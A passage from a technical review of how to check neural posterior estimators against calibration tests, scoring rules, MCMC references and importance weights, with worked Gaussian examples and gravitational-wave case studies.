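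The half-trained and cancelling posteriors do not meet the condition. They return a different distribution for every x, so grouping by the output is the same as grouping by x, and at a given x the true parameters do not follow q. A network that always returns the prior does meet the condition, because all datasets then belong to one group and the true parameters in that group follow the prior. A flow that uses only the first of ten measurements also meets it if the flow returns the exact posterior given that measurement.

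Few datasets have exactly the same learned posterior, so the tests use a kernel that measures how similar two posteriors are. An earlier test, SKCE, pairs each learned posterior once with the true parameter and once with a draw from that posterior, then compares the two sets of pairs using a form of MMD. The newer test, KCCSD, replaces averages over draws with the *score*, the gradient of log q(θ|x) with respect to θ, so it is suitable for models whose density is known only up to a constant. Either test can be used with a flow, which provides both draws and scores.

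Glaser and colleagues tested SKCE and KCCSD on Gaussian models with at most five dimensions. When the predicted spread was wrong only for some inputs, SKCE was more powerful with small samples, and KCCSD rejected the model almost every time with 256 or more data points. SKCE rejected correct models too often when its draws came from a badly tuned MCMC sampler, but a flow avoids this problem because its draws are independent. The experiments provide little evidence of how powerful either test would be for the posteriors of a large simulator.

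### Completeness in theory and power in practice

The theorems about the density ratio, TARP and CoLT establish that every error has a test quantity that reveals it. They do not provide a way to find that quantity without the true posterior, or specify how many simulations the test will need. A test that can detect every error in theory may therefore have less power in practice than a simple test aimed at the error that is present.

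A hand-picked quantity takes little computation and can be very sensitive if the analyst guesses the kind of error correctly. Modrák and colleagues needed about 20 simulations to detect that one of three observations had been ignored. A learned test requires less guesswork but uses simulations for training, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that it can miss errors if its networks are too small or poorly trained.

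How much completeness matters also depends on which errors are plausible. Modrák and colleagues found it hard to think of mistakes, other than ignoring data or getting the dependence between parameters wrong, that could arise by accident and still pass. They deliberately constructed a posterior with cancelling errors, which passed when they tested each parameter. Testing the absolute value of a parameter revealed the errors immediately, but they could not find a realistic problem for which a quantity like this was the best one to test.

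Their experience is mainly with programming errors and sampling algorithms. A network can also learn too weak a dependence on the data, like the half-trained network above, and this seems more likely than errors that cancel exactly. The quantities that expose a returned prior can expose this error too, so for a flow it makes sense to rank each parameter and at least one quantity that combines the parameters with the data. With 20 parameters, one more test lowers the Bonferroni threshold only from 0.25% to 0.24%.

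Extra quantities help less when the posterior is nearly right everywhere, because most quantities then have nearly correct ranks and finding the remaining error takes more simulations. When Modrák and colleagues added a small random bias to each learned posterior, tests of every quantity eventually detected it. Tests of the likelihood and of the difference between the parameters did so with noticeably fewer simulations.

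### The log score and the CRPS

A rank test checks whether the stated uncertainty is consistent with the errors. Unlike a scoring rule, it does not reward an approximation for learning more from the data. One scoring rule, the *log score*, is the NPE loss on held-out simulations with its sign reversed, so the true posterior scores highest on average.

The log score is hard to interpret alone, but the expected information gain compares it with the prior's score. In the Gaussian example, the exact posterior's gain averages 0.347, with a standard deviation of 0.71 across simulated pairs. With 100 pairs, the average gain would be about five standard errors above zero, enough to easily distinguish the exact posterior from an approximation that just returns the prior.

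A gain near zero can occur without a fault in the network if the data contain almost no information about the parameters. A network with a positive gain may still have more to learn. The half-trained network gains 0.235, but an analyst who did not know the exact posterior could not tell that 0.347 was possible. A better score from another network on the same simulations would reveal the shortfall.

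The *continuous ranked probability score* (CRPS) needs only draws. For one parameter with learned CDF Q and true value θ*, it is

CRPS = ∫ (Q(z) − 1(z ≥ θ*))² dz.

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) is the squared gap between the learned CDF and a step at the true value, integrated over all z. Lower is better, and the exact posterior has the lowest average score. One can estimate the score using draws from the learned posterior, as the mean distance from the draws to the true value minus half the mean distance between two draws.

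In *Robust parameter inference for Taiji via time-frequency contrastive learning and normalizing flows*, Sun, Liang and colleagues (2026) use the CRPS because they found coverage tests insufficient. Taiji is a planned space-based gravitational-wave detector, and their flow infers 11 properties of merging black holes from simulated signals that contain bursts of instrument noise. They check calibration with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test and with P-P plots, which compare the ECDF of the ranks with the diagonal.

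To examine the tests themselves, they ran a simpler experiment without gravitational-wave signals. They drew true values from a standard Gaussian and compared them with predicted distributions that had a shifted mean and a rescaled variance. A broad range of these distorted distributions passed the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. The CRPS was lowest near the undistorted distribution.

This is weaker evidence against rank tests than the examples at the start of this section. If the shift and the rescaling are the same for every simulation, as the description suggests, the ranks are not exactly uniform, and a test with enough simulations would reject every distorted distribution. Those that passed would then have done so because the test had too little power, whereas a rank test on the parameters cannot detect an approximation that returns the prior, however many simulations it uses. The CRPS also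 has no threshold for passing. Its minimum is informative for comparing many candidates, and Sun and colleagues use it this way on versions of their network.

The table shows how coverage and the two scores complement each other in the Gaussian example.

| Learned posterior | Coverage of central 90% intervals | NPE loss | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 90% | 1.072 | 0.399 |
| Standard deviation 0.8 times the true one | 81% | 1.130 | 0.403 |
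| Half-trained, N(x/4, 0.625) | 90% | 1.184 | 0.446 |
| Cancelling errors | 90% | 1.265 | 0.487 |
| Always the prior | 90% | 1.419 | 0.564 |

Of the four wrong posteriors, coverage detects only the narrow one, which is the best of the four by both scores. Its CRPS is 1% above the minimum, so an analyst who looked only at the CRPS could easily miss its overconfidence.

The CRPS also treats each parameter separately. If two parameters have a correlation of 0.9 in the true posterior, a flow that learns the right distribution for each but no correlation gets the same CRPS as the exact posterior, although its NPE loss is higher by 0.83.

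## How far can an MCMC reference be trusted?

Comparing a flow with MCMC draws measures its distance from the reference, which may be smaller or larger than its distance from the true posterior. A reference can be wrong in three ways. It may contain too few independent draws, so that chance shifts its mean and quantiles. Its chains may not have converged. Or the program may target a distribution other than the simulator's posterior, for example because its likelihood is approximate. A longer run reduces the noise and often fixes poor convergence, but it doesn't correct a wrong target.

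### Sampling noise

Successive MCMC draws resemble each other, so N of them carry less information than N independent draws. If ρₖ is the correlation between draws k steps apart, the effective sample size is

ESS = N / (1 + 2 Σₖ ρₖ).

If a chain's correlations fall off as 0.9, 0.81, 0.73 and so on, they sum to 9, and the ESS of N draws is N/19. The chain then needs 7,600 draws to reach an ESS of 400.

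The standard error of the reference mean is the posterior standard deviation divided by √ESS. With an ESS of 400, the standard error is 0.05 posterior standard deviations, so a gap smaller than that between the flow's mean and the reference mean is no evidence of a fault in the flow. Even a gap of 0.08 could easily be due to chance. The table gives the standard errors for a Gaussian posterior, with those of the mean and the quantile in units of the posterior standard deviation.

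| ESS | Mean | Standard deviation | 5% quantile | Probability held by a 90% region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.10 | 7.1% | 0.21 | 3.0 points |
| 400 | 0.05 | 3.5% | 0.11 | 1.5 points |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.7% | 0.02 | 0.3 points |

Noise matters less when the same error recurs across datasets. With 100 datasets and an ESS of 400 for each, the average gap between the means has a standard error of 0.005 posterior standard deviations. If the flow's mean were always 0.03 too low, the average would clearly show it, although no single comparison could.

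One chain can have a different ESS for each quantity. Many programs therefore report a *bulk ESS* for the centre of the posterior and a *tail ESS* for its 5% and 95% quantiles, and the two can differ a great deal. In *Amortized Factor Inference Networks for Posterior Inference*, Ko and Domke (2026) trained a network that takes a description of the model along with the data and returns a Gaussian posterior. For one group of test problems, their reference had a million draws per problem, but the lowest bulk ESS was about 649,000 and the lowest tail ESS was about 229,000. ESS can vary much more between quantities if the posterior has two separate peaks. A chain that moves freely within each peak but rarely crosses between them has a high ESS for positions within a peak and a very low one for each peak's share of the probability.

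Distances such as the Wasserstein distance have no simple formula for their noise, but an analyst can measure it. Baruah split the reference draws into two halves and computed the distance between them. Both halves come from the same distribution, so this distance is a *noise floor*, and a flow's distance from the reference suggests an error only if it is larger. For a posterior with one peak, the flow's distance was 0.029 and the floor was 0.049, so the comparison revealed no error. For a posterior with three peaks, the distance was 0.135 and the floor was 0.085, which Baruah took as a clear difference.

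That second conclusion depends on a single split. Elsewhere in the paper, Baruah gives three more floors for this three-peaked posterior, from 0.091 to 0.137, and the highest is above the flow's distance. An analyst should repeat the split many times and compare the flow's distance with the whole range of floors. Halving the sample also raises the floor, by a factor of about 1.4 for one-dimensional Wasserstein distances. A second run from new starting points avoids halving the sample, and the distance between runs also includes any differences due to poor convergence.

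### What convergence diagnostics can miss

To see what a value of R̂ means, let W be the average variance within a chain and V the variance of the chains' means. For long chains,

R̂ ≈ √(1 + V/W).

At the usual R̂ limit of 1.01, V/W is 0.02, so the chains' means typically differ from their common centre by 0.14 posterior standard deviations. The average of four such chains has an error of about 0.07, which corresponds to an ESS of only 200. At the looser limit of 1.05, the error is 0.16. A reference therefore needs a high ESS as well as an acceptable R̂.

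Current versions of R̂ split each chain in half, so a slow drift appears as a difference between the halves. They also use the ranks of the draws instead of their values, which keeps extreme draws from dominating. Computing R̂ again on the draws' distances from the median detects chains with the same centre but different spreads.

All these versions detect disagreement, so they miss a fault that every chain shares. Suppose a posterior has two distant peaks with 81% and 19% of the probability. Four chains each settle in one peak, with probability equal to that peak's share, and never leave it. In 43% of cases, all four settle in the larger peak. R̂ is then close to 1 and the ESS may be high, but the reference lacks 19% of the posterior. Widely spread starting points reduce this risk only if some of them lead to the smaller peak.

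Divergent transitions are another warning sign when the sampler is HMC. HMC proposes a new draw by simulating the motion of a particle in small steps, during which the particle's total energy should stay nearly constant. The software records a *divergence* when the energy error grows rapidly because the steps are too coarse. In a funnel-shaped posterior, all the chains may fail to enter the narrow end and so be biased in the same way. R̂ can miss this bias because the chains agree with each other, but divergences can reveal it. The absence of divergences is only weak evidence that the chains are unbiased, because chains that never come near a difficult region record no divergences there.

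For one set of references, Ko and Domke required an R̂ of at most 1.01, a bulk ESS of at least 1,000, a tail ESS of at least 400 and no divergences. These limits are sensible, but a tail ESS of 400 still leaves a standard error of 0.11 posterior standard deviations in the estimated 5% quantile.

### Chains that converge to the wrong posterior

In the Gaussian example, suppose a programmer enters the noise standard deviation as 1.1 instead of 1. At x = 3, the chains converge to N(1.36, 0.55) instead of the true posterior N(1.5, 0.5). The reference mean is 0.20 posterior standard deviations too low, yet every diagnostic is good and repeated runs agree. An analyst who compared an exact flow with this reference would wrongly attribute the discrepancy to the flow.

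Approximations to the likelihood have the same effect. The HMC reference for the epidemic models in an earlier section divided time into small steps, and many other models need a numerical solver for differential equations. The reference should target the posterior of the simulator that generated the flow's training data. If that simulator uses a coarse solver and the reference uses a finer one, the gap between the flow and the reference includes the effect of the simulator's numerical error, which the flow should reproduce.

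A simulator may also contain steps that have no counterpart in the likelihood. Hülskamp and colleagues list several such steps in the simulators used to train current prediction networks for tabular data. These simulators leave some variables unobserved, turn continuous values into categories, and may set class boundaries using the whole dataset. One also discards datasets that fail a filter. Such a filter leaves the posterior at an accepted dataset unchanged if the simulator redraws both the parameters and the data after each rejection. If the simulator instead keeps the parameters and redraws only the data until a dataset passes, the posterior gains a factor of 1/P(pass|θ), which the ordinary likelihood omits.

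Hülskamp and colleagues concluded that they could not apply MCMC directly to these simulators. They replaced the part that generates outcomes with a small neural network whose weights have a known prior, and trained new prediction networks on the modified simulators. This gave them a likelihood they could compute, but for a simpler problem than the original.

### From the reference to the true posterior

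Let p be the true posterior, q the learned posterior, and r the distribution that the reference draws come from. Total variation distance obeys the triangle inequality, so the distance from q to p cannot exceed the distance from q to r plus the distance from r to p. If TV(q, r) = δ and TV(r, p) is at most ε, then

δ − ε ≤ TV(q, p) ≤ δ + ε.

The lower limit follows from applying the same inequality to the distance from q to r.

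Suppose the best possible classifier separates the flow's draws from the reference draws with 55% accuracy, so the total variation distance δ between the flow and the reference is 0.10. Suppose also that the reference is within ε = 0.03 of the true posterior. The flow's distance from the true posterior is then between 0.07 and 0.13, and its 90% credible region contains at least 77% of the true posterior probability. If ε were 0.10 or more, the flow could match the true posterior exactly.

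For the reference that missed a peak with 19% of the probability, ε is 0.19. An exact flow would look faulty because it would also be a distance of 0.19 from this reference, while a flow that missed the same peak would match the reference perfectly.

The bound also limits what we can conclude from a benchmark of two flows. The flow closer to the reference is certain to be closer to the true posterior only if the two flows' distances from the reference differ by more than 2ε.

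The same bound holds for the Wasserstein distance and for MMD (though not for its square), but not for KL divergence, which violates the triangle inequality. If δ comes from a trained classifier, only the lower limit remains valid, because a poor classifier understates the distance. Sampling noise also makes δ uncertain, and the analyst has to allow for this in addition to ε.

Two reference runs that agree do not supply ε. If the runs come from distributions r₁ and r₂, the triangle inequality gives

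TV(r₁, r₂) ≤ TV(r₁, p) + TV(r₂, p).

If the runs are 0.10 apart, at least one of them must be 0.05 or more from the true posterior. However, agreement between runs does not limit how large their error could be. For example, two runs with the mistyped noise level would agree exactly, although both would be 0.08 from the true posterior at x = 3. Agreement between different algorithms in independently written programs is stronger evidence that the runs are accurate, because the programs are less likely to share a fault, but it still does not bound the error.

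An analyst can sometimes calculate ε for solver error. If a more accurate solver changes the log-likelihood by at most c in either direction, the two posteriors differ by at most tanh(c/2) in total variation, which is about c/2 when c is small. For example, a maximum change of 0.1 gives an ε of about 0.05. However, the analyst can check the change only at a limited number of parameter values, such as the reference draws, so the bound may not hold in regions that the chains missed.

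### How large reference errors have been

The most direct way to measure a reference's error is to run the sampler on a problem with an exact answer. Baruah did this for a particle physics problem whose posterior has four parameters and two separate peaks. The posterior is a product of two factors with two parameters each, so Baruah could compute it by numerical integration on a fine grid. Changing the grid altered each peak's share of the probability by less than 0.0001.

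| Method | Share of the larger peak |
|---|---|
| Numerical integration | 0.811 |
| MCMC | 0.809 |
| Flows with a single Gaussian base | 0.824 ± 0.001 |
| Flows with a two-Gaussian base | 0.819 ± 0.006 |

The MCMC error of 0.002 was much smaller than the flows' errors of 0.013 and 0.008, so this reference was accurate enough to detect them. The ± values give the spread across five trained flows. For the single Gaussian base, this spread was less than a tenth of the error. All the flows learned from the same weighted sample, which had an effective size of about 10,000, and Baruah suggests that they can share its bias. Agreement between networks, like agreement between chains, therefore does not bound the error.

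The exact share also depends on how one assigns draws to the peaks. Baruah split the draws at the midpoint between the peaks. Assigning each draw to the physical solution it belongs to would give an exact share of 0.822, and comparing that with the flows' 0.824 would miss nearly all of the bias. Checking whether the draws reproduce the observed data would not reveal the bias either, because both peaks predict the same measurement.

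Ko and Domke tested their sampler on 30 problems whose Gaussian posteriors have exact formulas, using four chains of a million draws each. The reference means were off by 0.0006 on average, and the relative error in the covariances was 0.0026. On 18 of these problems, their network's errors were 0.047 and 0.073, so the reference error was negligible by comparison. This is strong evidence that the reference is accurate for Gaussian posteriors. For their other problems, which include Student-t and Laplace priors, the evidence comes from diagnostics. These were excellent, with no R̂ above 1.00004, but they could not rule out a peak that every chain had missed.

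### When the reference is no better than the network

Hülskamp and colleagues had no exact answers for their neural-network model. The posterior over its weights has too many peaks to explore completely, so they judged the sampler by its predictions. For each task they ran 24 chains, with 50,000 warm-up steps and 10,000 sampling steps per chain, and averaged the predictions. Using more than about twelve chains improved the average prediction very little.

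They measured the KL divergence of the trained network and of a single chain from this average. One large network's divergence was 1.7 times the single chain's with 64 observations and 5.5 times with 4,096. With 4,096 observations, the network's predictions also fell outside the range of all 24 chains for more than a third of the inputs. A 25th chain would be expected to do so for about 2 in 25 inputs, or 8%.

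On average, the network's error was several times larger than the reference error estimated from the disagreement between chains. This comparison assumes that the chains did not share a substantial error, which their disagreement would not reveal. Most of the network's error occurred near the boundary between the two classes, where the chains also disagreed most, so a large gap between the network and the reference at a single input there could come from an error in either one.

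The researchers had a second source of evidence that does not require this assumption. They had simulated the outcomes, so they could score both the network and the reference against them. The difference between the two average log losses is

E[log r − log q] = E[KL(p‖q)] − E[KL(p‖r)],

where p, q and r now stand for the exact, learned and reference predictions. If the reference has the lower loss, it is closer to the exact answer on average. In the classification tests the reference did have the lower loss, though only slightly.

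In some regression tasks, when the noise was low and the datasets were at their largest, the network instead did better than the pooled chains, whose predictions were too wide. Pooling gives every chain equal weight, even one stuck in a region with very little posterior probability. An analyst who looked only at the distance between network and reference would have attributed the difference to error in the network. Hülskamp and colleagues also report that in an earlier study of such networks, the MCMC reference had performed worse than the network it was supposed to check.

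The same kind of scoring works for a flow, with the true parameters in place of the outcomes. MCMC gives draws but no normalised density, so the CRPS is easier to use than the log score.

In *Linear PFN*, Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues (2026) also scored their network and its reference against known true values. The network estimates which predictors, and which interactions between them, belong in a linear regression. With up to five predictors there are at most 1,450 possible models, so they could compute the exact posterior by summing over all of them. With ten predictors there are about 3.6 × 10¹⁶, so they used MCMC instead.

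The F₁ score measures selection accuracy and is 1 when a method selects exactly the right effects. The network scored 0.030 below the exact posterior on the smaller problems and 0.050 below the MCMC sampler on the larger ones. The sampler met its convergence criteria in only 93% of runs, but this is unlikely to explain the larger gap, because failed runs would tend to lower the sampler's score and so narrow the gap. The network and the sampler selected the same effects in five of seven published datasets with real outcomes. The true effects in the other two are unknown, so it is unclear which method was right.

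### Testing the sampler with SBC

Exact answers usually exist only for simple versions of a problem, but SBC can test the sampler on the full problem and detect both poor convergence and a wrong target.

Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues applied it to 3,120 reference posteriors in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk* (2026). The posteriors came from regression problems they had built to test methods that estimate uncertainty. For each problem, they drew a function from a known prior, generated noisy data from it, and computed the posterior under the same prior. The functions were Gaussian processes, sums of regression trees or small neural networks. Gaussian processes have an exact posterior, and the other two needed MCMC. The researchers note that only a coding mistake or an unconverged sampler could make these references wrong.

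The rank histograms were flat for all three types. The central 90% intervals contained the true function values 89.9% of the time for Gaussian processes, 90.2% for trees and 90.1% for neural networks. Draws made without using the data could also pass these checks, so the researchers confirmed that the posterior means followed the true functions closely, with median correlations between 0.94 and 1.00.

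When computed separately for 104 groups of ten problems each, coverage ranged from 88% to 93% for Gaussian processes, 88% to 92% for trees and 84% to 96% for neural networks. Because the Gaussian-process posteriors are exact, their range shows how much coverage can vary by chance. The wider range for neural networks may mean that some groups have poor references. But these networks produce smooth functions, so neighbouring points tend to be covered or missed together, which alone would make coverage more variable.

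As a separate check on convergence, quadrupling the tree sampler's warm-up on two of the largest datasets changed coverage by less than 0.3 percentage points and the posterior standard deviations by at most about 5%.

SBC can still miss errors that matter in a comparison. In the Gaussian example, the sampler with the mistyped noise level has 91.3% coverage at the 90% level. Detecting this difference at three standard errors would take about 4,500 datasets, each with its own MCMC run. Yet at x = 3 the same mistake shifts the reference by 0.20 posterior standard deviations, which is four standard errors with an ESS of 400. Posterior SBC can test the sampler on datasets closer to the observed one, but it misses a wrong prior. Comparing the program's log-likelihood with a separately written version at a few parameter values takes much less computation and would expose this mistake.

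### Datasets on which the sampler fails

Some chains will fail their diagnostics, and the simplest response is to leave those datasets out. Wizgall and colleagues kept a neural-network problem only if R̂ was at most 1.05 at every point where they evaluated the function. They replaced the random seeds that failed, which were 5.3% of the seeds when the training data covered the whole range of inputs and 8.6% when they left out the outermost fifth.

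Dropping the datasets on which the sampler fails can make a flow look better than it is. Samplers tend to fail on posteriors with several peaks or sharp curvature, and many of these are also hard for flows to approximate. Suppose an analyst drops 8.6% of the datasets, and on the rest the flow's 90% regions contain 90% of the reference probability on average. The average over all the datasets could be anywhere from 82% to 91%, depending on the dropped ones.

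Wizgall and colleagues replaced the failed seeds for all three types of function, so all three still used the same seeds. This replacement does not undo the selection among the neural-network problems, because the other types used different functions and data. They also repeated their ranking of methods using only neural-network problems with R̂ below 1.01 everywhere, and no method moved by more than one place. The borderline problems they had kept therefore had little effect on the ranking, but the check could not include the problems they had dropped.

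Dropping one chain and keeping the rest is even riskier. The chain that disagrees with the others may be stuck in a region of negligible probability, or it may be the only one that found a second peak. Comparing the posterior density in the two places is not enough to tell which, since a broad, low peak can hold more probability than a tall, narrow one. The analyst can rerun the sampler from both places or use a method designed for posteriors with several peaks.

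For simulated datasets, the analyst can still test the flow where the reference failed. Given the dataset, whether a sampler fails depends only on its own randomness, not on the true parameter. The exact posterior is therefore still calibrated within the group of failed datasets, and the analyst can measure how often the flow's credible regions contain the true parameters in that group. If 86 of 1,000 datasets fail, coverage at the 90% level has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, which is small enough to show whether the flow is badly overconfident on the datasets excluded from the comparison.

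## Can importance weights take the place of a reference?

An analyst who can compute the likelihood does not have to run MCMC to make use of it. A flow provides the density q(θ|x) of each of its draws, so the analyst can give every draw θᵢ an *importance weight*,

wᵢ = p(x|θᵢ) p(θᵢ) / q(θᵢ|x).

By Bayes' theorem, this weight is p(x) times the ratio of the true posterior density to the learned one. Since p(x) is the same for every draw, an exact flow gives equal weights. An inexact flow gives large weights to draws from regions where it places too little probability. Weighted averages over the draws estimate the mean, quantiles and other summaries of the true posterior. This method, *importance sampling*, both tests the flow at the observed dataset and corrects its output.

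Uneven weights carry less information than equal ones. For n weighted draws, the effective sample size is

ESS = (Σᵢ wᵢ)² / Σᵢ wᵢ²,

which is n when all the weights are equal and close to 1 when a single draw dominates. The ratio ε = ESS/n is the *sample efficiency*.

In the Gaussian example, if the learned standard deviation is s times the true one, the efficiency approaches √(2s² − 1)/s² as n grows. For the narrow flow, with s = 0.8, this limit is 83%, so about 12,100 of its draws are equivalent to 10,000 independent draws from the true posterior, the number Magnusson and colleagues require of a reference. If s is below 0.71, the weights have infinite variance and the efficiency falls towards zero as n grows.

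The long-run efficiency ε also bounds the flow's error, provided the flow covers the whole posterior. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a learned 90% region holds at least 0.9 − 0.3√(1/ε − 1) of the true posterior probability. This lower bound is 76% at an efficiency of 83%, and zero at 10%. But a low efficiency does not show that the flow is badly wrong about any one parameter, because the efficiencies of independent parameters multiply. If 15 such parameters all have the narrow flow's error, the overall efficiency is 6%.

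### The largest weights

The ESS can be misleadingly high when the sample has missed the rare draws with the largest weights. Vehtari, Simpson and colleagues (2024), in *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling*, therefore examine how heavy the upper tail of the weights is. From 2,000 draws, they take the 134 largest weights and fit a generalized Pareto distribution to them. The m-th moment is finite only if the distribution's shape parameter k is below 1/m, so a k above 0.5 means infinite variance, as *Exploring Pareto smoothing in sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) notes. The method then replaces the largest weights with evenly spaced quantiles of the fitted distribution, which makes the estimates more stable.

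The value of k also determines how quickly the error falls as draws are added. Without smoothing, halving the error takes four times as many draws if k is below 0.5, about ten times if k is 0.7, and about a thousand times if k is 0.9. Vehtari and colleagues consider the smoothed estimates reliable if the fitted value, k̂, is below 0.7. With fewer than about 2,000 draws, the limit drops to 1 − 1/log₁₀(n) for n draws, which is 0.5 for 100 draws.

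For a Gaussian flow that is too narrow, k = 1 − s². The table compares k and the efficiency with the accuracy of the flow's own intervals.

| Learned standard deviation, relative to the true one | k | Long-run efficiency | True probability held by the flow's 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0 | 59% |
| 0.6 | 0.64 | 0 | 68% |
| 0.8 | 0.36 | 83% | 81% |
| 1.25 | Below 0 | 93% | 96% |
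| 2 | Below 0 | 66% | 99.9% |

Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2018), in *Yes, but Did It Work?*, proposed k̂ as a test of approximate posteriors and treated a value below 0.5 as evidence that the approximation is close enough to the truth. The table does not support that reading, since the narrow flow passes the test easily. *Validated Variational Inference via Practical Posterior Error Bounds* (2019) also found small values of k̂ for poor approximations, and uses k̂ only to decide whether importance sampling will work. An analyst who relies on a low k̂ should therefore report the weighted draws, not the original ones.

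Yao and colleagues also point out that k̂ is a local check. They add that, unlike an HPD region, k̂ stays the same under a change of variables, because the change multiplies both densities by the same factor and leaves their ratio unchanged.

### A peak that the flow missed

Suppose again that a posterior has two distant peaks holding 81% and 19% of the probability, and that a flow reproduces the larger peak exactly but gives the smaller one no probability. Every draw then comes from the larger peak, where the true density is 0.81 times the learned one throughout. All the weights are therefore equal, the efficiency is 100%, and there is no heavy tail for k̂ to detect, even though the flow has missed the smaller peak entirely. Reweighting cannot repair the error because there are no draws in that peak.

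In practice, a flow usually gives every region some probability, but the amount may be too small to matter. If one draw in 10,000 comes from the smaller peak, a sample of 2,000 draws misses that peak 82% of the time. If one draw does land there, its weight is about 2,300 times that of any other draw, and the ESS drops from 2,000 to about 3.

The NPE loss makes such failures less likely, because the KL divergence from p to q is infinite when q misses a peak entirely. Standard variational inference minimises the divergence in the other direction, which in this case would be only 0.21. *Neural Importance Sampling for Rapid and Reliable Gravitational-Wave Inference* (Dax, Green and colleagues, 2022) concludes that NPE is guaranteed not to miss secondary peaks.

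That guarantee applies to the ideal loss, not to a trained network. If the flow puts one draw in 10,000 in the smaller peak, the divergence at that dataset is 1.26. If only 1% of datasets have a second peak, missing it this badly every time adds 0.013 to the average loss. Training also offers no protection on real data that differ from the simulations. Dax, Green and colleagues report that their flow occasionally gives too little probability to parts of the posterior for real signals. They advise checking low-efficiency results by plotting the estimate of p(x) against the number of draws, because the estimate jumps when a draw with a very large weight appears.

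Comparing the average weight, which estimates the *evidence* p(x), with an accurate estimate from another method can also reveal a peak that no draw has reached. The logarithm of the average weight has a standard error of √((1 − ε)/(nε)). In the two-peak example, the average weight is 0.81 p(x), so the estimated log evidence is 0.21 too low.

*Nested sampling*, an algorithm that starts from the prior and moves through regions of increasing likelihood, provides such an estimate. Dax, Green and colleagues compared it with their own method, DINGO-IS, which reweights draws from a flow trained on gravitational-wave signals. For the event GW151012, the log evidence was −16412.88 ± 0.01 from the weights and −16412.73 ± 0.09 from nested sampling. The difference of 0.15 is less than two standard errors, so it may be due to chance. If it were real, the flow would have missed 14% of the posterior.

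They trained a separate flow on about a million draws from nested sampling and reweighted its output to get a second evidence estimate. If the original flow had missed a region that nested sampling found, the second estimate should have been higher. It was −16412.89, almost the same as the first. They acknowledge that this test is not fully independent, since both estimates rely on importance sampling with a flow.

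In *Accelerated Bayesian parameter estimation and model selection for gravitational waves*, Polanska, Wouters and colleagues (2024) estimate the evidence from MCMC draws instead. Their estimates agreed with those from nested sampling. The method took a fifth of the time with four parameters and a fifteenth with eleven, although it ran on a GPU and nested sampling ran on 16 processor cores. As with any reference, agreement between the chains and the flow would not rule out a peak that both had missed.

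A simpler safeguard is to draw a tenth of the proposals from the prior, as Lueckmann and colleagues did for their references, and to use the mixture's density in the weights. This works well unless the missing peak holds a tiny fraction of the prior's probability. If it holds a millionth, ten million proposals will include, on average, about one prior draw from the peak.

### From flow draws to MCMC

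Weights can also help an analyst decide which datasets need MCMC. Li, Vehtari and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Bayesian Workflow*, train a flow, check it with SBC on simulated data, and then process each observed dataset in up to three steps:

1. Take 2,000 draws from the flow, and accept them if the dataset resembles the training data.
2. Otherwise, reweight the draws with Pareto smoothing, and accept the result if k̂ is at most 0.7.
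3. If k̂ is higher, start 2,048 short MCMC chains from the flow's draws, and accept the result if the chains pass a convergence check.

They tried the procedure on four problems: the distribution of extreme values, a regression with yes-or-no outcomes, mouse behaviour in perception experiments, and human decision times. The table gives the share of datasets that each step settled and the total time, including training.

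| Problem | Datasets | Flow alone | Reweighting | MCMC | Unsettled | Total time | Estimated time with MCMC for all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme values | 1,000 | 52.3% | 35.7% | 8.7% | 3.3% | 15 min | 85 min |
| Yes-or-no regression | 10,000 | 95.2% | 4.3% | 0.6% | 0 | 5 min | 688 min |
| Mouse behaviour | 8,526 | 84.6% | 14.3% | 0.8% | 0.3% | 37 min | 2,217 min |
| Decision times | 15,000 | 90.0% | 5.5% | 3.7% | 0.8% | 659 min | 11,594 min |

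The first step accepted most datasets without weighting them, so its high acceptance rates are not evidence of accurate posteriors. In the regression problem, all the test data came from the same model as the training data, and the first step is designed to reject about 5% of such datasets. Of the 481 it rejected, 56 (12%) then had a k̂ above 0.7. The failure rate among the accepted datasets may be lower, because they were closer to the centre of the training data, but it could still be above zero.

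Li and colleagues compared samples of the results with long MCMC runs. The reweighted draws were nearly as accurate as those from the third step, while the draws accepted in the first step were less accurate and occasionally poor. They recommend reweighting the draws for every dataset when accuracy is important. Reweighting took between 0.05 and 2 seconds per dataset, so this would often be practical.

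Flow draws that failed the k̂ test were still often useful as starting points for the chains. In tests on 20 datasets per problem, they shortened warm-up for the extreme-value and decision-time problems but made little difference for the regression. For mouse behaviour, random starting points were better at first.

Munteanu, Hinderhofer and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional neural networks for multimodal X-ray and neutron scattering inversion*, refine draws in a similar way. They use flow matching to infer the structure of thin films from reflected X-rays and neutrons, then start an ensemble of MCMC chains from the draws. They check the network by comparing the draws before and after refinement.

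MCMC refinement and reweighting correct different errors. Suppose a flow finds both peaks in the earlier example but assigns half the probability to each. Chains started from its draws can correct the shape of each peak, but if they cannot cross between peaks, the shares stay at 50% each. The draws before and after refinement would then have the same wrong shares. Importance weights would correct the shares to 81% and 19%, at an efficiency of 72%. Neither method would recover a peak with no draws in or near it.

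### Gravitational waves

Gravitational-wave astronomers have tested reweighted flows extensively because they can compute the likelihood, though slowly. Dax, Green and colleagues compared their results with MCMC for two events. They measured the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is related to KL but symmetric. For GW151012, it averaged 0.0090 per parameter before reweighting and 0.0007 after. Nested sampling differed from the same MCMC run by 0.0011. The efficiency for this event was 12.5%, so a flow can be inefficient and still yield an accurate weighted posterior.

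They then analysed 42 events, each with two models of the signal. In *Flexible Gravitational-Wave Parameter Estimation with Transformers*, Kofler, Dax and colleagues (2025) trained one network, DINGO-T1, to handle different combinations of detectors. In *BilbyFlow*, Pinchbeck, Thrane and colleagues (2026) added a flow to a widely used analysis package.

| Source | Signals | Median efficiency |
|---|---|---|
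| Dax, Green and colleagues | 42 real events, two signal models | 10.9% and 4.4% |
| Kofler and colleagues | 48 real events | 4.2% |
| Kofler and colleagues | Simulated, with one, two or three detectors | 26.9%, 6.8% and 3.3% |
| Pinchbeck and colleagues | 38 real events | 7% |
| Pinchbeck and colleagues | 256 simulated events in Gaussian noise | 1.49% |

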